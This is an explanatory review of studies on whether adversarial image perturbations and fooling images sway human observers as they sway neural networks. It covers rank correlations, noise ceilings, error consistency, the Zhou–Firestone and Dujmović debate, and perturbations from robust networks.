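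They also say they would be wrong if a perturbation made people choose "crocodile" over "banana" for a picture of a banana that they had looked at directly for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. Nobody has reported such a result. The paired-choice experiments used perturbations of about this size, but participants never had to choose between the real object and the target. People also made few mistakes when classifying single images, even at 16 levels, which supports the conjecture.

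The conjecture and the 2023 results are compatible. Wichmann and Geirhos deny that tiny perturbations can override what people see, while Veerabadran and colleagues show that they can influence people's choices when the image doesn't settle the answer. Wichmann and Geirhos also accept that the 2018 perturbations were "more than just arbitrary noise to humans". The disagreement is partly about whether an image that only slightly biases people's choices should be called an "adversarial example".

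*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that, among small CIFAR-10 pictures perturbed by common attacks, those that fool the best networks often fool people too. The study contrasts this with the earlier finding of Elsayed and colleagues that small perturbations generally have little effect on people's accuracy when they have enough time. According to the study, the original labels of many of these images no longer match what people see. The perturbation may have damaged or changed the object itself, which is easier in a tiny picture. People's mistakes on such images show that the original class has become hard to recognise, but not that people lean towards the class the attacker chose.

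## How closely does an unseen network's bias track human bias?

People in the paired-choice experiments leaned towards the predicted version by a few percentage points on average, but an average can't show whether the images that sway people most also sway networks most. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this by comparing people's bias with an unseen network's bias on each image. The two were positively correlated in all three experiments, with coefficients between 0.13 and 0.29. These correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small, and some of the agreement may come from pooling different budgets and target classes.

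### Bias for a single stimulus

A stimulus here is one pair of pictures, made from the same photograph at a particular budget. Its human bias is

human bias = share of people who chose the predicted version − 0.5

If 15 out of 24 people choose the predicted version, the human bias is 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points. Network bias is the same lean in the unseen network. When the question is about cats, one way to measure it is to subtract the network's pooled "cat" score for one version from its score for the other. This difference gives both the size and direction of the lean, while the network's choice gives only the direction.

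A difference in scores and a share of people have different units. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, avoids this problem by using only the order of the stimuli. The researcher ranks all the stimuli by human bias, ranks them again by network bias, and takes the difference d between each stimulus's two ranks. With n stimuli and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. For example, suppose the network ranks five stimuli 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and people rank them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5. The two ranks differ by 1 for the first four stimuli and by 0 for the last, so Σd² is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

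Real data contain many ties, since 24 people can produce only 25 different shares. Tied stimuli each get the average of the ranks they occupy, and ρ is then the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

### The three correlations

Each experiment had 1,536 stimuli, and the probability of such a correlation arising by chance was below 0.001 in every case.

| Experiment | ρ | Shared variation in ranks (ρ²) | How often the stimulus with more network bias also has more human bias |
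|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (more or less like its own class) | 0.13 | 2% | 54% |
| 3 (another class, against a mirrored pattern) | 0.29 | 8% | 60% |
| 4 (two different target classes) | 0.18 | 3% | 56% |

The last column converts ρ into how often someone using the network would correctly guess which of two randomly chosen stimuli sways people more. Guessing without the network would be right 50% of the time. The percentages are approximate because the conversion assumes that both biases follow roughly bell-shaped distributions.

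With 1,536 unrelated pairs of ranks, chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.026, positive or negative. Even 0.13 is five times that. The correlation in Experiment 3 exceeds the other two by more than chance would easily explain, while the difference between Experiments 2 and 4 is small enough to be accidental. If the same photographs appeared at several budgets, the stimuli were not fully independent, and these comparisons are somewhat less certain.

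### How noise lowers a correlation

Part of the reason the correlations are low is that the researchers could measure human bias only roughly. In Experiment 4, 389 people each made 96 ordinary choices, which comes to about 24 choices per stimulus if they were spread evenly. For a share near one half, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 24) ≈ 0.10

A stimulus with no effect on people will therefore often show a bias of 10 points in either direction, which is more than the average effect in any of the experiments. This noise changes how the stimuli rank by measured human bias, so even a network that perfectly predicted every stimulus's true effect on people could not reproduce the measured order.

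The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the highest value that such a perfect predictor could reach, known as the noise ceiling:

noise ceiling = √( spread² / (spread² + error²) )

"Spread" is the standard deviation of the true biases across stimuli, and "error" is the standard error of each measurement. If the true spread were 0.08, for example, the ceiling would be √(0.0064 / 0.0168), or about 0.62. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.29 by that ceiling gives about 0.47.

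The assumed spread makes a large difference to the result:

| Assumed true spread | Noise ceiling | Experiment 2, corrected | Experiment 3, corrected | Experiment 4, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

None of the corrected figures is a measurement. The formula is also exact only for ordinary correlations and approximate for ranks.

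The bell-shaped distribution of biases that Veerabadran and colleagues found in Experiment 4 doesn't show how much the stimuli truly differ in their effects, because noise alone would produce a similar shape even if every stimulus had the same effect. A later version of the experiment provides better evidence that they do differ, since it found stimuli that influenced separate groups of people, with some stimuli more effective than others. Anyone with the published responses could estimate how much the effects vary by randomly splitting the people who judged each stimulus into two halves and checking how well the halves agree.

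### Does the correlation hold within a budget and a class?

More seriously, each correlation pools four budgets and four targets or pairs of targets. Human bias grows with the budget, and network bias very probably does too. That alone could produce a correlation, even if the network could not predict which of two images at the same budget would sway people more.

Suppose people lean about 2 points towards the target for every image at 2 levels and about 10 points at 16 levels, with only random variation around those values. Suppose the network's bias is also small at 2 levels and large at 16. The two biases are then unrelated within either budget, but when both budgets are combined, most stimuli with a large network bias also have a large human bias.

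The paper's statistics allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. In Experiment 4, average human bias varied about four times as much as chance would produce, both between budgets and between target pairs. Chance variation is about half a point for a budget's average, which comes from all 389 people, and about one point for a target pair's average, which comes from about 97 people. So the averages varied by roughly 2 points between budgets and 4 points between target pairs.

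If the true spread is 8 points, as in the illustration above, the measured biases of individual stimuli would have a total spread of about 13 points. In an extreme case, the network's bias would depend only on the budget and the targets, and would rise and fall exactly as the human averages do. The pooled correlation would then be roughly 0.3 in Experiment 4. The same calculation gives roughly 0.3 for Experiment 3 and 0.2 for Experiment 2.

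Pooling could therefore, in principle, account for correlations as large as the reported ones, but it probably accounts for less, because a real network's bias also differs between images with the same budget and target. If these differences made up half the variation in the network's bias, the figure of 0.3 would fall to about 0.2. Pooling can also hide agreement, for instance if the network is most sensitive to the targets that affect people least.

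The paper's main text gives only the pooled correlations. A better test would calculate ρ separately for each combination of budget and target, then average the results. If the stimuli divide evenly, there are 16 groups of 96 stimuli. A single group's ρ would be too noisy to rely on, with a typical chance error of about 0.10, but the average of all 16 would be about as precise as the pooled figure.

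Shuffling the data can also help, but only within each combination of budget and target. Shuffling across budgets would remove a correlation whether it came from pooling or from individual images.

### How independent is the unseen network?

The six attacked networks were all trained on ImageNet, and the unseen network may have learned from the same photographs. In Experiment 4, an unseen network usually chose the predicted version even at 2 levels, so it responded to much of what the attacked networks responded to.

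The networks' shared training on ImageNet limits how far the result generalises, because a network trained on different pictures, or without labels, might rank the stimuli quite differently. A correlation with one network can't show how much the choice of network matters. The shared training doesn't make the correlation with people spurious, though, since the people did not learn to see from ImageNet.

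### Agreement in rank is not agreement in strength

Spearman's correlation (ρ) ignores the size of the biases. If every human bias were ten times smaller, the order of the stimuli would be the same and so would ρ. The correlation is therefore compatible with the large difference in sensitivity between people and networks.

The correlation ρ also ignores the overall direction of human bias. Subtracting 20 points from every human bias would mean that people leaned away from the target on most images, but ρ would not change. The evidence that people lean the same way as networks comes from the average bias. The correlation additionally shows that the amount of human bias is somewhat predictable from the network's bias.

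The correlation doesn't show that people and the network reach their answers by the same process. Both might respond more strongly to some perturbations for a reason that has little to do with recognising cats, such as how visible the perturbations are. Visibility is a less likely explanation because it has no clear link to human bias, but there could be others.

### Error consistency

Researchers more often compare people and networks by checking whether they make mistakes on the same images. These are usually ordinary photographs, or photographs degraded by blur, noise or another distortion not designed to fool a particular network. The standard measure is error consistency, written κ.

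Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain how it works. Two observers, such as a person and a network, classify the same images, and the researcher marks each answer right or wrong. The observed agreement p_obs is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. Two accurate observers will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

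κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp),  where  p_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies. If both observers are right 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they agree on 80% of the images, κ is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. Klein and colleagues prove that when the accuracies are equal, it is as if one observer copied a fraction κ of the other's answers, here about 38%, and gave the rest independently.

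κ is harder to interpret when the accuracies differ. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and a network 95%, and the person also gets wrong every image that the network gets wrong. Their mistakes overlap as much as they can, yet κ is only about 0.22. If the network makes no mistakes, κ is 0 for any person who makes some. A very accurate network can therefore have a low κ simply because it makes few mistakes.

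Error consistency also measures a different kind of agreement from the correlation of biases. Some photographs are hard for everyone, perhaps because the object is small or partly hidden, and this alone can make people and networks fail on the same ones. In a paired choice, both versions show the same object, so a hard photograph doesn't favour either one. A network could therefore share many of people's ordinary mistakes without its bias predicting which perturbations sway them. The values of ρ and κ look similar but can't be compared, because ρ compares rankings and κ compares right and wrong answers.

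### From 2021 to the newest models

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 networks, and typically four to six people, on each of 17 sets of altered images. People's mistakes matched other people's more closely than any network's did.

Klein and colleagues reanalysed those data with confidence intervals, which the original lacked. The gap between people and networks remained, but the ranking of the networks was much less certain because every network's interval overlapped with those of the networks ranked next to it. They found that an interval can be about 0.2 wide even with 400 images, and they recommend using at least 1,000.

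Networks have since become much more accurate on distorted images without a matching rise in their error consistency with people. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six artificial distortions that were unlikely to appear in any training set, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles of other pictures. They tested 58 networks and collected 11,400 answers from 19 people. The best networks were at least as accurate as the best people, but the networks' error consistency ranged from 0 to 0.4, much as it had for older networks. They conclude that the networks succeed by using different strategies from people. That may be right, but a network much more accurate than people would have low error consistency with them whatever strategy it used.

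Blurring images before giving them to a network can raise the score without retraining. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) did this with the 2021 images and a large network from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. They compared the network with Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had adapted to classify pictures.

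| Observer | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, filter optimised to match people | 0.38 | 73% |

Imagen had held the record, and some researchers thought this was because it had learned to generate pictures. Wolff and colleagues point out that Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Doing the same to OpenCLIP's images was enough for OpenCLIP to overtake Imagen.

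The researchers suggest that blurring works because people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, too briefly to take in much fine detail. The blur also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to exactly the human level. Matching accuracy makes a higher κ possible, so it may explain some of the gain. The result for the optimised filter is probably a little too high, because the researchers tuned and tested it on the same images.

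*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same human data after grouping the distortions by how much they reduced people's accuracy. Convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers on mildly difficult images, but less human-like ones on very difficult images. Here too, pooling all the images would have hidden both results.

Xu and colleagues also found that networks of related design tended to resemble people in similar ways. None of the networks they tested agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with one another, but they did not test the latest commercial models.

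Some of those models do better, at least on one task. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes that ten people had already classified. Four commercial models were more accurate than people, and their error consistency with people was at least as high as that between one person and another. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. But the other 30 models that were more accurate than people fell short of that level, typically reaching about 78% of it.

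Eighty images are far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend, so the order of the leading models may not be reliable. Athreya and Malladi also stress that agreement with people's answers does not imply human-like internal mechanisms.

People's agreement with one another depends on how they view the pictures, so there is no single human level of agreement for a network to reach. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people questions about 960 pictures and compared their answers with those of 20 vision-language models. When people saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, one person's consistency with the majority of the others averaged 0.37. When they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked, it rose to 0.63.

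The models' resemblance to people also depended on how long people saw the picture. Models that process the picture and the question separately made mistakes most like those of people who had only glimpsed the picture, though the similarity was only about what the models' accuracy would predict. Models that process the two together, such as recent GPT and Gemini models, tended to make mistakes more like those of people who had looked for longer. Kang and colleagues draw no conclusions about shared mechanisms from this. Given these differences, error consistency measured after a 200-millisecond glimpse may be a poor guide to the paired-choice experiments, in which people had unlimited time.

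## Are people perceiving what the network perceives, or making educated guesses?

Psychologists have debated this question mainly using fooling images, which are patterns that show no recognisable object but that a network confidently labels as one. People pick the network's label for these images more often than chance would predict, but how much more often depends heavily on the other answers available. This suggests that much of their success comes from ruling out labels that don't fit. The doubt about whether people see what the network sees also applies, in part, to small perturbations of photographs.

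### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested people on images that other researchers had made to fool networks. Most of their experiments used patterns that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had produced in 2015 with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps altering a pattern until a network labels it with high confidence. One of them is a round golden blob that the network AlexNet labels "bagel". These three researchers had described such images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but had not tested that claim on anyone.

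Zhou and Firestone showed people 48 fooling images, told them that a machine had named each one and sometimes gave surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer. When people chose between the machine's label and a random label from another image, they picked the machine's 74% of the time. When they chose from all 48 labels, 88% of people matched the machine at above-chance rates. In another group, asked only "What is this?", the figure was 90%, so the result didn't depend on people trying to think like a machine.

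Zhou and Firestone recognised that colour alone might explain the two-label result, since someone could prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for a golden blob because bagels are golden. So they ran another version using the network's first and second choices, which for this image were "bagel" and "pretzel". People still leaned towards the first choice, and the researchers concluded that people can appreciate "deeper features" of the images. They also point out that nobody had designed these images with human vision in mind, whereas Elsayed and colleagues had built a model of the eye into their attack.

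They argued that a person who picks the best label from a list is doing much the same task as the network, and that agreement between the two implies that they use some of the same features. They did not argue that people recognise a bagel in the blob. A person can report that a cloud looks like a dog without appearing to be one, but a network can't report that difference because it has to choose from a fixed list of labels.

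### 88% of people, 10% of answers

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the 88% is a share of people, not of answers. Someone who picks at random from 48 labels for each of 48 images will match the network's label once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. A person could therefore choose a different label from the network's on 46 of the 48 images and still be counted in the 88%.

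To show what this measure gives when there is no agreement at all, Dujmović and colleagues imagined blindfolded participants. The probability of exactly k matches is

P(k) = C(48, k) · (1/48)ᵏ · (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from 48. This gives 36.4% for no matches and 37.2% for one, which leaves 26.4% for two or more. The share of blindfolded people who count as agreeing is then 26.4% + 37.2%/2, or about 45%.

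They preferred the average share of images on which a person and the network agree, and calculated it for all eight experiments:

| Images and answers offered | People counted as above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
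| Fooling images, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static, 8 options | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, 9 options | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured 3D objects, 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

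Of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels, not one matched the network on half the images.

The journal published the reviews, and Firestone is named as one of the reviewers. A reviewer who writes as an author of the 2019 study defends the original measure by arguing that if 95% of people on a diet lose some weight, nobody can say the diet is totally ineffective, even though the figure doesn't measure how much they lost. The reviewer also considers 10% against 2% impressive, because people answered within a few seconds and can't have read all 48 labels. A chance level of 45% also makes 88% look better, since most readers would have assumed 50%.

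A stricter test also supports these points. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), a blog post, checked whether each person's score was statistically distinguishable from guessing. In the first experiment with 48 labels, 47.4% of people passed. Dujmović and colleagues had put the figure at 58% in a draft. If everyone had guessed, only about 2% would have passed. Many people therefore did agree with the network more often than expected by chance, but on only a few images each.

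The same post gives a reason to discount the result for digits. People were told that the machine had misread each digit and had to say what the machine had read instead. They answered "8" far more often than anything else, whatever the network's answer was.

People still dispute what the 2019 study claimed. According to the reviewer, it only set out to refute the idea that the images are totally unrecognisable. Dujmović and colleagues reply that Nguyen and his co-authors had said only that such images are possible, and had noticed that some make sense once you know the label. They also quote stronger phrases from the 2019 paper, such as "surprisingly universal agreement". The paper makes both the strong claim and the modest one that the images are not totally unrecognisable, and the data support the modest one.

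### How the other answers change the result

Agreement between people and the network varied widely from image to image. One pattern that the network labels "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence. When people chose from 48 labels, agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images, and the network's label ranked ninth or tenth on average among people's choices. The reviewer objected that agreement was above chance for the other 27 images, which are a majority, and for 41 images when people chose between two labels.

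Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using a visible feature, such as a colour or a curve, to eliminate labels. They tested this with ten of the fooling images and four labels per image. One group of 100 people saw the network's label with three random ones. Another 100 saw it with three labels that the researchers had picked for sharing a visible feature with the image. For a glowing orange curve that the network classifies as a volcano, they picked "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

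People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternative labels were random and 28.5% of the time when they were competing ones. Guessing among the four labels would give 25%. People would score about 50% if they could always rule out two labels and then guessed between the other two. The network assigned more than 99% confidence to its label with all 999 alternatives available.

The reviewer called this close to "double-dipping", because the researchers chose labels that looked right to them and then found that they looked right to others. Zhou and Firestone had already shown that a closer competitor lowers agreement, from 74% to 62% in the table above. Dujmović and colleagues accept the danger of double-dipping and don't claim that agreement would be near chance with all 1,000 labels. Their narrower conclusion holds up, since people who could identify a single category in these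 images would not have chosen a lighter or a lamp so readily. They also question the earlier test with the second-ranked label. A network that assigns over 99% confidence to its first choice assigns almost none to its second, so the second-ranked label need not be the alternative people are most likely to choose.

### Choosing the images

The choice of image matters as much. Nguyen and his co-authors made five fooling images for each category, and the network was equally confident about all of them. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the category, then showed the selected images to two new groups with random alternative labels. Agreement with the network was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst. For "tile roof", agreement was 75% with one image and about 17% with another.

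In an earlier version, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), the researchers picked the images themselves. They added the vote after the reviewers complained. Voting for the least fitting image still makes low agreement likely, so the result doesn't tell us what a typical fooling image is like. But it counts against the idea that people and the network share a representation of tile roofs. If they did, any image the network confidently classifies as a tile roof should look at least somewhat like one to people. Zhou and Firestone had expected attacks to produce a mixture of legible and illegible images.

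Some kinds of image produced almost no agreement. With ten answers to choose from, people agreed with the network on about 26% of fooling images made for ImageNet networks. For patterns made to fool a network that reads handwritten digits, agreement was 13.5% for regular patterns and 10.4% for noise-like ones. Even the 13.5% may be partly due to habit, because people favoured the answers 0 and 1.

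Dujmović and colleagues then made their own noise-like images by starting from random pixels and following a network's gradient until the network was more than 99% confident of a class. People saw three such images next to five real photographs of the class and had to pick the image that belonged with the photographs. They did no better than chance overall, and they didn't score significantly above chance on any single image.

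The reviewer accepts this result but attributes it to acuity, since the eye may not pick up patterns that a network receives as exact numbers. Dujmović and colleagues point out that acuity can't explain everything, because some attacks fool networks by changing an object's colour or pose, which people can easily see. Another weakness of the experiment is that the researchers did not report whether AlexNet and ResNet-18, the two networks the images were made for, recognised each other's images. If they did not, people's failure would be weak evidence about human vision in particular, since a second network would have failed too.

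### Images that fool nine networks out of ten

The reviewers raised this problem, and Dujmović and colleagues ran a fifth experiment in response. They started with 10,000 images from ten runs of the 2015 evolutionary algorithm and passed them to ten convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, from the older AlexNet to ResNet-50. They kept 20 images that at least nine of the ten networks confidently gave the same label. If networks and people process images in similar ways, people should find these images easier to interpret than images that only one network labels confidently.

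As before, 100 people chose between the network's label and three random ones, and 100 others chose between the network's label and three competing ones. This time the researchers found the competing labels by asking 20 people to write down three names for each image, then looking for ImageNet categories that fitted those suggestions.

People again did well with random labels. With competing labels they did slightly worse than chance, compared with slightly better than chance in the first experiment. The new images had a much stronger effect on networks than the earlier ones, but were no easier for people to identify.

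The researchers also compared pairs of observers. Two randomly chosen networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time. The researchers put agreement between a random network and a random person at about 10%, which looks too low. People picked the networks' shared label slightly less than 25% of the time, and nearly every network gave that label, so the figure should be nearer 20%. Both figures are below the 25% expected from guessing among four labels. People agreed with one another more than with the networks, so they found something in the images, but it usually led them to a different label from the one the networks gave.

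Three features of the design favoured this outcome:

- The high agreement between networks comes from the selection. If nine of ten networks give the same label, at least 36 of the 45 possible pairs agree, which is already 80%.
- One of the researchers looked through the images beforehand and removed any that really did resemble their category. This is reasonable if the aim is to study images that don't look like their label, but it also removes the cases in which networks and people would have agreed.
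- The competing labels came from what people said the images looked like. Other people were bound to find them attractive, and a score below chance means only that the network's label fits less well than people's own suggestions.

People scored far above chance in the comparison with random labels, which avoids the last problem. These images therefore contain some cue to the network's label, although it may only be a colour or a texture.

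The result bears on what Zhou and Firestone call the "knowable noise" conjecture, which is that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target class if the perturbation is visible, if it transfers robustly between systems, and if the attacked system recognises ordinary images about as well as people do. The score with random labels fits a weak version of the conjecture, in which the image looks to people more like its target than like most other things. The results with competing labels contradict a strong version, in which the image looks to people more like its target than like anything else.

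The fifth experiment shows that strong transfer between networks doesn't guarantee transfer to people. Ten convolutional networks trained on the same photographs may share cues that people ignore. This result is consistent with Elsayed and colleagues' finding that perturbations which transferred strongly between networks also influenced people who saw the images briefly.

### Does the objection reach small perturbations?

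People can reason from the visible shapes and colours in a fooling image, and no real object competes with them. But Zhou and Firestone did not expect their result to extend to small perturbations of photographs. They doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the perturbed panda, even when forced to choose. They wrote that such changes are often too small to alter any pixel on a screen, so failing to notice them would reflect the limits of eyes and monitors more than how people recognise objects.

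The paired-choice experiments support a partly different answer, since people leaned slightly towards the target even at 2 levels. Veerabadran and colleagues designed them with this dispute in mind. They thought the changes in the earlier images were so obvious that someone could make an "educated guess" about how another person would answer.

Their strongest protection against this is switching the question between, say, "cat" and "truck" for the same two pictures, which cancels out any general preference for one picture. People must therefore have responded to something that made each version fit its own target better. At 2 levels they are unlikely to have done this deliberately, because participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. The results also avoid the problem with the 88% figure, because the researchers report how strong people's preference was on average.

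But a guess can depend on the question and still be superficial. If one perturbation adds a trace of fur-like texture and the other a trace of straight edges, people could match them to "cat" and "truck" without either picture looking like a cat or a truck. All four pairs in that experiment combined an animal with a manufactured object, so a single cue that separates animals from objects could produce the whole effect. These pairs are more like the random labels in the fooling-image experiments than the competing ones, and a harder test would use similar animals, such as a cat and a fox.

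The 2018 experiment comes closer to such a test because its paired answers were more alike, such as spider and snake. People also leaned towards the target even on pictures of unrelated things, so a crude cue like "animal" is an unlikely explanation. However, its perturbations had budgets of at least 32 levels, so the result doesn't show what happens with a budget of 2 levels.

People also couldn't answer that neither omelette looked like a cat, so a lean of 2 percentage points might come from a slight change in how the picture looks or in how people choose when they see no difference. The choices alone can't show which. In their 2019 experiment, Dujmović and colleagues asked people how confident they were and found confidence far below the network's 99.6%. Similar ratings would be informative for paired choices too. A smaller worry is that Veerabadran and colleagues told people their answers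 would be compared with a machine's, which might have encouraged some to guess at the machine's answer. With fooling images, however, it made almost no difference whether people were asked about the machine or about the picture.

Dujmović and colleagues commented on the 2018 study before the paired-choice experiments. They accept that superficial and non-robust features may play some part in human vision, but stress that people's accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points while networks confidently gave the wrong label. Veerabadran and colleagues interpret the small effects they found as evidence that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. The two readings overlap, since a faint fur-like texture is both a superficial feature and a statistical pattern.

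They disagree more about whether such overlap makes networks good models of human vision. Dujmović and colleagues think a model should also ignore the cues that people ignore, and current networks don't do this with noise-like images. In a later reply to commentators, Bowers and colleagues agree that networks will have an important role in modelling vision, but still think many claims about how closely networks correspond to people are unjustified.

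## Which networks produce perturbations that people respond to?

Perturbations from robust networks change how people classify images far more than equally large perturbations from standard networks. With perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 30, Gaziv and colleagues used a robust network to make people name a chosen wrong class about 60% of the time, while a standard network's perturbations had no such effect. Architecture also seems to matter, but the evidence is weaker.

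### Convolutional networks and transformers

Veerabadran and colleagues compared the two main designs of image classifier, convolutional networks and vision transformers. The early layers of a convolutional network combine only neighbouring pixels, while self-attention in a vision transformer lets every patch of the picture draw on all the others. The designers of convolutional networks borrowed ideas from the visual cortex, where early cells also respond to small regions, whereas self-attention comes from language processing.

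The researchers kept other differences between the designs small. For each design, they attacked two networks together. All four networks were trained on the same photographs, first from a large in-house Google collection and then from ImageNet. The two pairs were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 86.3% for the convolutional pair and 86.6% for the transformers.

They first repeated Experiment 4, in which the two versions of a photograph have perturbations towards different classes. People chose the predicted version 51.5% of the time when the perturbations came from convolutional networks and 52.5% when they came from transformers. Both figures are reliably above chance, but the difference between them is not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

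Experiment 5 compared the two designs directly. Each photograph had two versions, one made with each pair of networks, and both had a perturbation of 16 levels towards the same class. The researchers asked 396 people which version looked more like that class (cat, dog, bird or bottle). People picked the transformers' version 60% to 63% of the time (95% interval).

This preference is much larger than we would expect from the earlier test. If the two kinds of perturbation differed only in how strongly they biased people toward the target, then based on the earlier results of 51.5% and 52.5%, people should choose the stronger kind about 51% of the time in a direct comparison. Experiment 5 used only the largest perturbation budget, which may explain part of the gap.

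Experiment 5 also lacks the main safeguard of Experiment 4, in which people answered two different questions about the same pair, so that a general liking for one version cancelled out. In Experiment 5, anything that drew people to the transformers' version would count in its favour, even if it had nothing to do with cats. Veerabadran and colleagues found no credible evidence that the two versions differed in brightness or contrast, which excludes the most obvious causes. Researchers could also show people two versions that are both perturbed towards "cat" and ask which looks more like a truck. If people still preferred the transformers' version, the preference would not be specific to the target.

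### Shape and edges

Veerabadran and colleagues suspect that people prefer the transformers' perturbations because transformers rely more on shape, as people do. Researchers measure this reliance with pictures whose shape and texture suggest different classes, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A network's shape bias is how often it classifies such pictures by shape rather than texture. It was 46.9% for the transformers and 41.7% for the convolutional networks. This difference fits the explanation, but it is only about five points, and both kinds of network still chose texture more often than shape.

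The perturbations themselves looked different too. Those from transformers seemed to follow the outlines of objects in the photograph, while those from convolutional networks had less visible structure. The researchers measured this in three steps:

1. They smoothed each perturbation with a filter that removes fine noise but leaves strong edges in place.
2. They ran a standard edge detector, which marks the places where values change sharply.
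3. They counted the marked points and called the total the "edge strength".

The transformers' perturbations had significantly greater edge strength. People also tended to prefer the version with more edges, but the correlation across image pairs was only 0.16 (95% interval from 0.06 to 0.25). Someone who knew only the edge strengths could correctly guess which of two image pairs produced the stronger preference about 55% of the time.

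Noise in people's choices lowers that correlation, so edges may matter more than it suggests. But the measure is crude because it counts edges within the perturbation and ignores where they fall on the photograph. A pattern that strengthens a dog's outline can get the same count as one that draws lines across the sky. Edges are a plausible part of the explanation, but the analysis doesn't show that they cause the preference.

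### Image statistics or architecture?

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that perturbations shift people's and networks' judgments in the same direction because both are sensitive to "higher-order statistics" of natural images, and that architectural details matter less. The simplest image statistics describe single pixels, such as how many are dark. Second-order statistics describe pairs of pixels, such as how similar two pixels tend to be at a given distance. Higher-order statistics describe patterns across many pixels, such as a contour that continues smoothly around a body.

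This conclusion rests largely on elimination. Perturbations from transformers affected people at least as much as those from convolutional networks. They should have had less effect if people responded mainly because convolutional networks resemble the visual cortex. This is good evidence against a rough anatomical resemblance as the main cause.

This result is weaker evidence for image statistics in particular, because the two designs shared more than the photographs. They also learned the same labels for the same task, and people use those categories too. The agreement with people might come from the categories as much as from the photographs. An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the architecture fixed and training one network with labels and another without. Li and colleagues found that perturbations transferred poorly between networks trained in such different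 ways, so the effect on people might well change too.

The mirrored patterns in Experiment 3 give the conclusion some independent support. People preferred the original perturbation to its mirror image, so they must have responded to how it fitted the photograph. The simplest statistics of the perturbation alone do not capture that fit.

### Steering people with robust networks

Gaziv and colleagues attacked only ResNet-50s and varied their training. One network was standard, and the others were adversarially trained at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

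The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then pressed one of nine buttons, each labelled with a kind of animal. They had no time limit for answering, and the buttons changed places on every trial.

Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle, which anyone paying attention could name. The researchers used these to estimate how often each person pressed a button at random, and corrected the results accordingly. If a person answers at random on a share λ of trials, the usual correction starts from

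observed rate = (1 − λ) · true rate + λ/9

and solves for the true rate. With λ at 10%, for example, an observed rate of 55% becomes a corrected rate of about 60%.

The strongest effects came from the network trained at a budget of 3. When the researchers used it to move pictures away from their original class, with a perturbation budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched that class. When they targeted a particular class instead, people chose it about 60% of the time. Comparing this with the 11% expected from guessing understates the effect, because someone who can clearly see a dog will almost never answer "crab".

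Training with a larger budget did not always make a network's perturbations more effective. The network trained at a budget of 10 also steered people reliably, but at a given size its perturbations disrupted their answers less than those from the network trained at 3. The network trained at 1 was much less effective than either. The smallest budget at which the target rate rose above 10% was about 9 for the network trained at 3 and about 11 for the one trained at 10. Spread evenly over the picture, a perturbation of length 9 would change each pixel value by about 6 levels out of 255, which is within the range used in the paired-choice experiments.

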